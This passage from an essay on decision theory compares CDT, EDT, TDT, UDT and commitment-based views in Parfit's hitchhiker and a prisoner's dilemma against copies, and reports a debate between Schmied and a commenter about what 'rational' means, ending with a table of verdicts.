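One could go back further and ask which policy would have looked best before anyone wrote the code. A different policy in the original code would have changed both the agent and the version that the researcher studies, so by causal reasoning from that moment, the program should refuse to pay. But the agent could not have made this commitment because it did not yet exist, and if it acts on the commitment anyway, it is following advice meant for its programmer.

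Even this does not help with twins that have no common origin, because no earlier choice of policy caused both players' acts. An agent that takes logical dependence into account cooperates with such a twin without needing such a choice.

### Rational action or the word "rational"

Schmied's proposal led to an argument about whether the two sides disagree about more than the meaning of a word. He quotes Paul Christiano, who thinks academic philosophers have ignored UDT and related theories partly because of a semantic disagreement about what decision theory is for and what words like "right" mean.

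A commenter whom Schmied addresses as Wei objected to giving up the word "rational" to make the advice more acceptable. The commenter thought it more important to settle what "rational" means, because rationality is central to what we should do. The commenter also thought it made no sense to concede that we should force our future selves to be irrational without first ruling out the simpler view that we should always do what is rational.

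Schmied answered that in conversation it can help to agree on smaller claims before discussing the deepest disagreements. He added that one could equally say that decision theory covers one part of rationality and commitment theory the other. The commenter asked whether this was the clearest way to think about rationality or just the most palatable, and worried that it would persuade people in the short run but leave them with a muddled concept. Schmied replied that anyone who distinguishes EDT from CDT, and updateless from updateful theories, already recognises two parts. He suspected that the commenter really cared about metaphysical claims such as "you are your algorithm", which Schmied's framing plays down.

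Two people who agree about every act may differ only over a word. Someone who has made the great commitment and someone who follows FDT can both pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker case, though the first calls the payment irrational and the second calls it rational. But some disagreements about copies are about how to act. When an agent meets its copy without having made any commitment, it defects if it follows CDT and cooperates if it follows TDT.

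Another reader asked what someone actually facing the bomb should do, and why. Schmied called this a question that FDT's supporters need to answer. Loyalty to her past self explains why the person might take the fatal box, but not why she should be loyal once it can no longer help her. In the copy game, a cooperator can instead answer that she will get 2 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects. A causal decision theorist would reject this as a reason, and their disagreement would be about how to compare acts.

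### The verdicts side by side

The table below shows what an agent chooses against a player with the same program and inputs, in the game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each player cares only about its own payoff and cannot tell whether it is the original. Someone copies the agent after it has begun to run, either before ("earlier") or after ("later") its chance to bind or rewrite itself.

The letters mark verdicts that depend on an assumption:

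- **a:** The agent's policy counts as fixed from its first moment, so that copying passes it on. If changing the policy would change only one player's acts, the agent defects.
- **b:** The agent's uncertainty about its own choice is uncertainty about reasoning that it shares with the other player, and not about a fault in its own hardware.
- **c:** The agent can make sense of supposing that its program gives an output that it does not in fact give.

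| Theory | Copy made later | Copy made earlier | Twin without a common origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| **CDT bound in advance** | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| **Son-of-CDT** | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| **Updateless CDT** | Cooperate (a) | Cooperate (a) | Defect |
| **EDT** | Cooperate (b) | Cooperate (b) | Cooperate (b) |
| **TDT** | Cooperate (c) | Cooperate (c) | Cooperate (c) |
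| **UDT** | Cooperate (c) | Cooperate (c) | Cooperate (c) |
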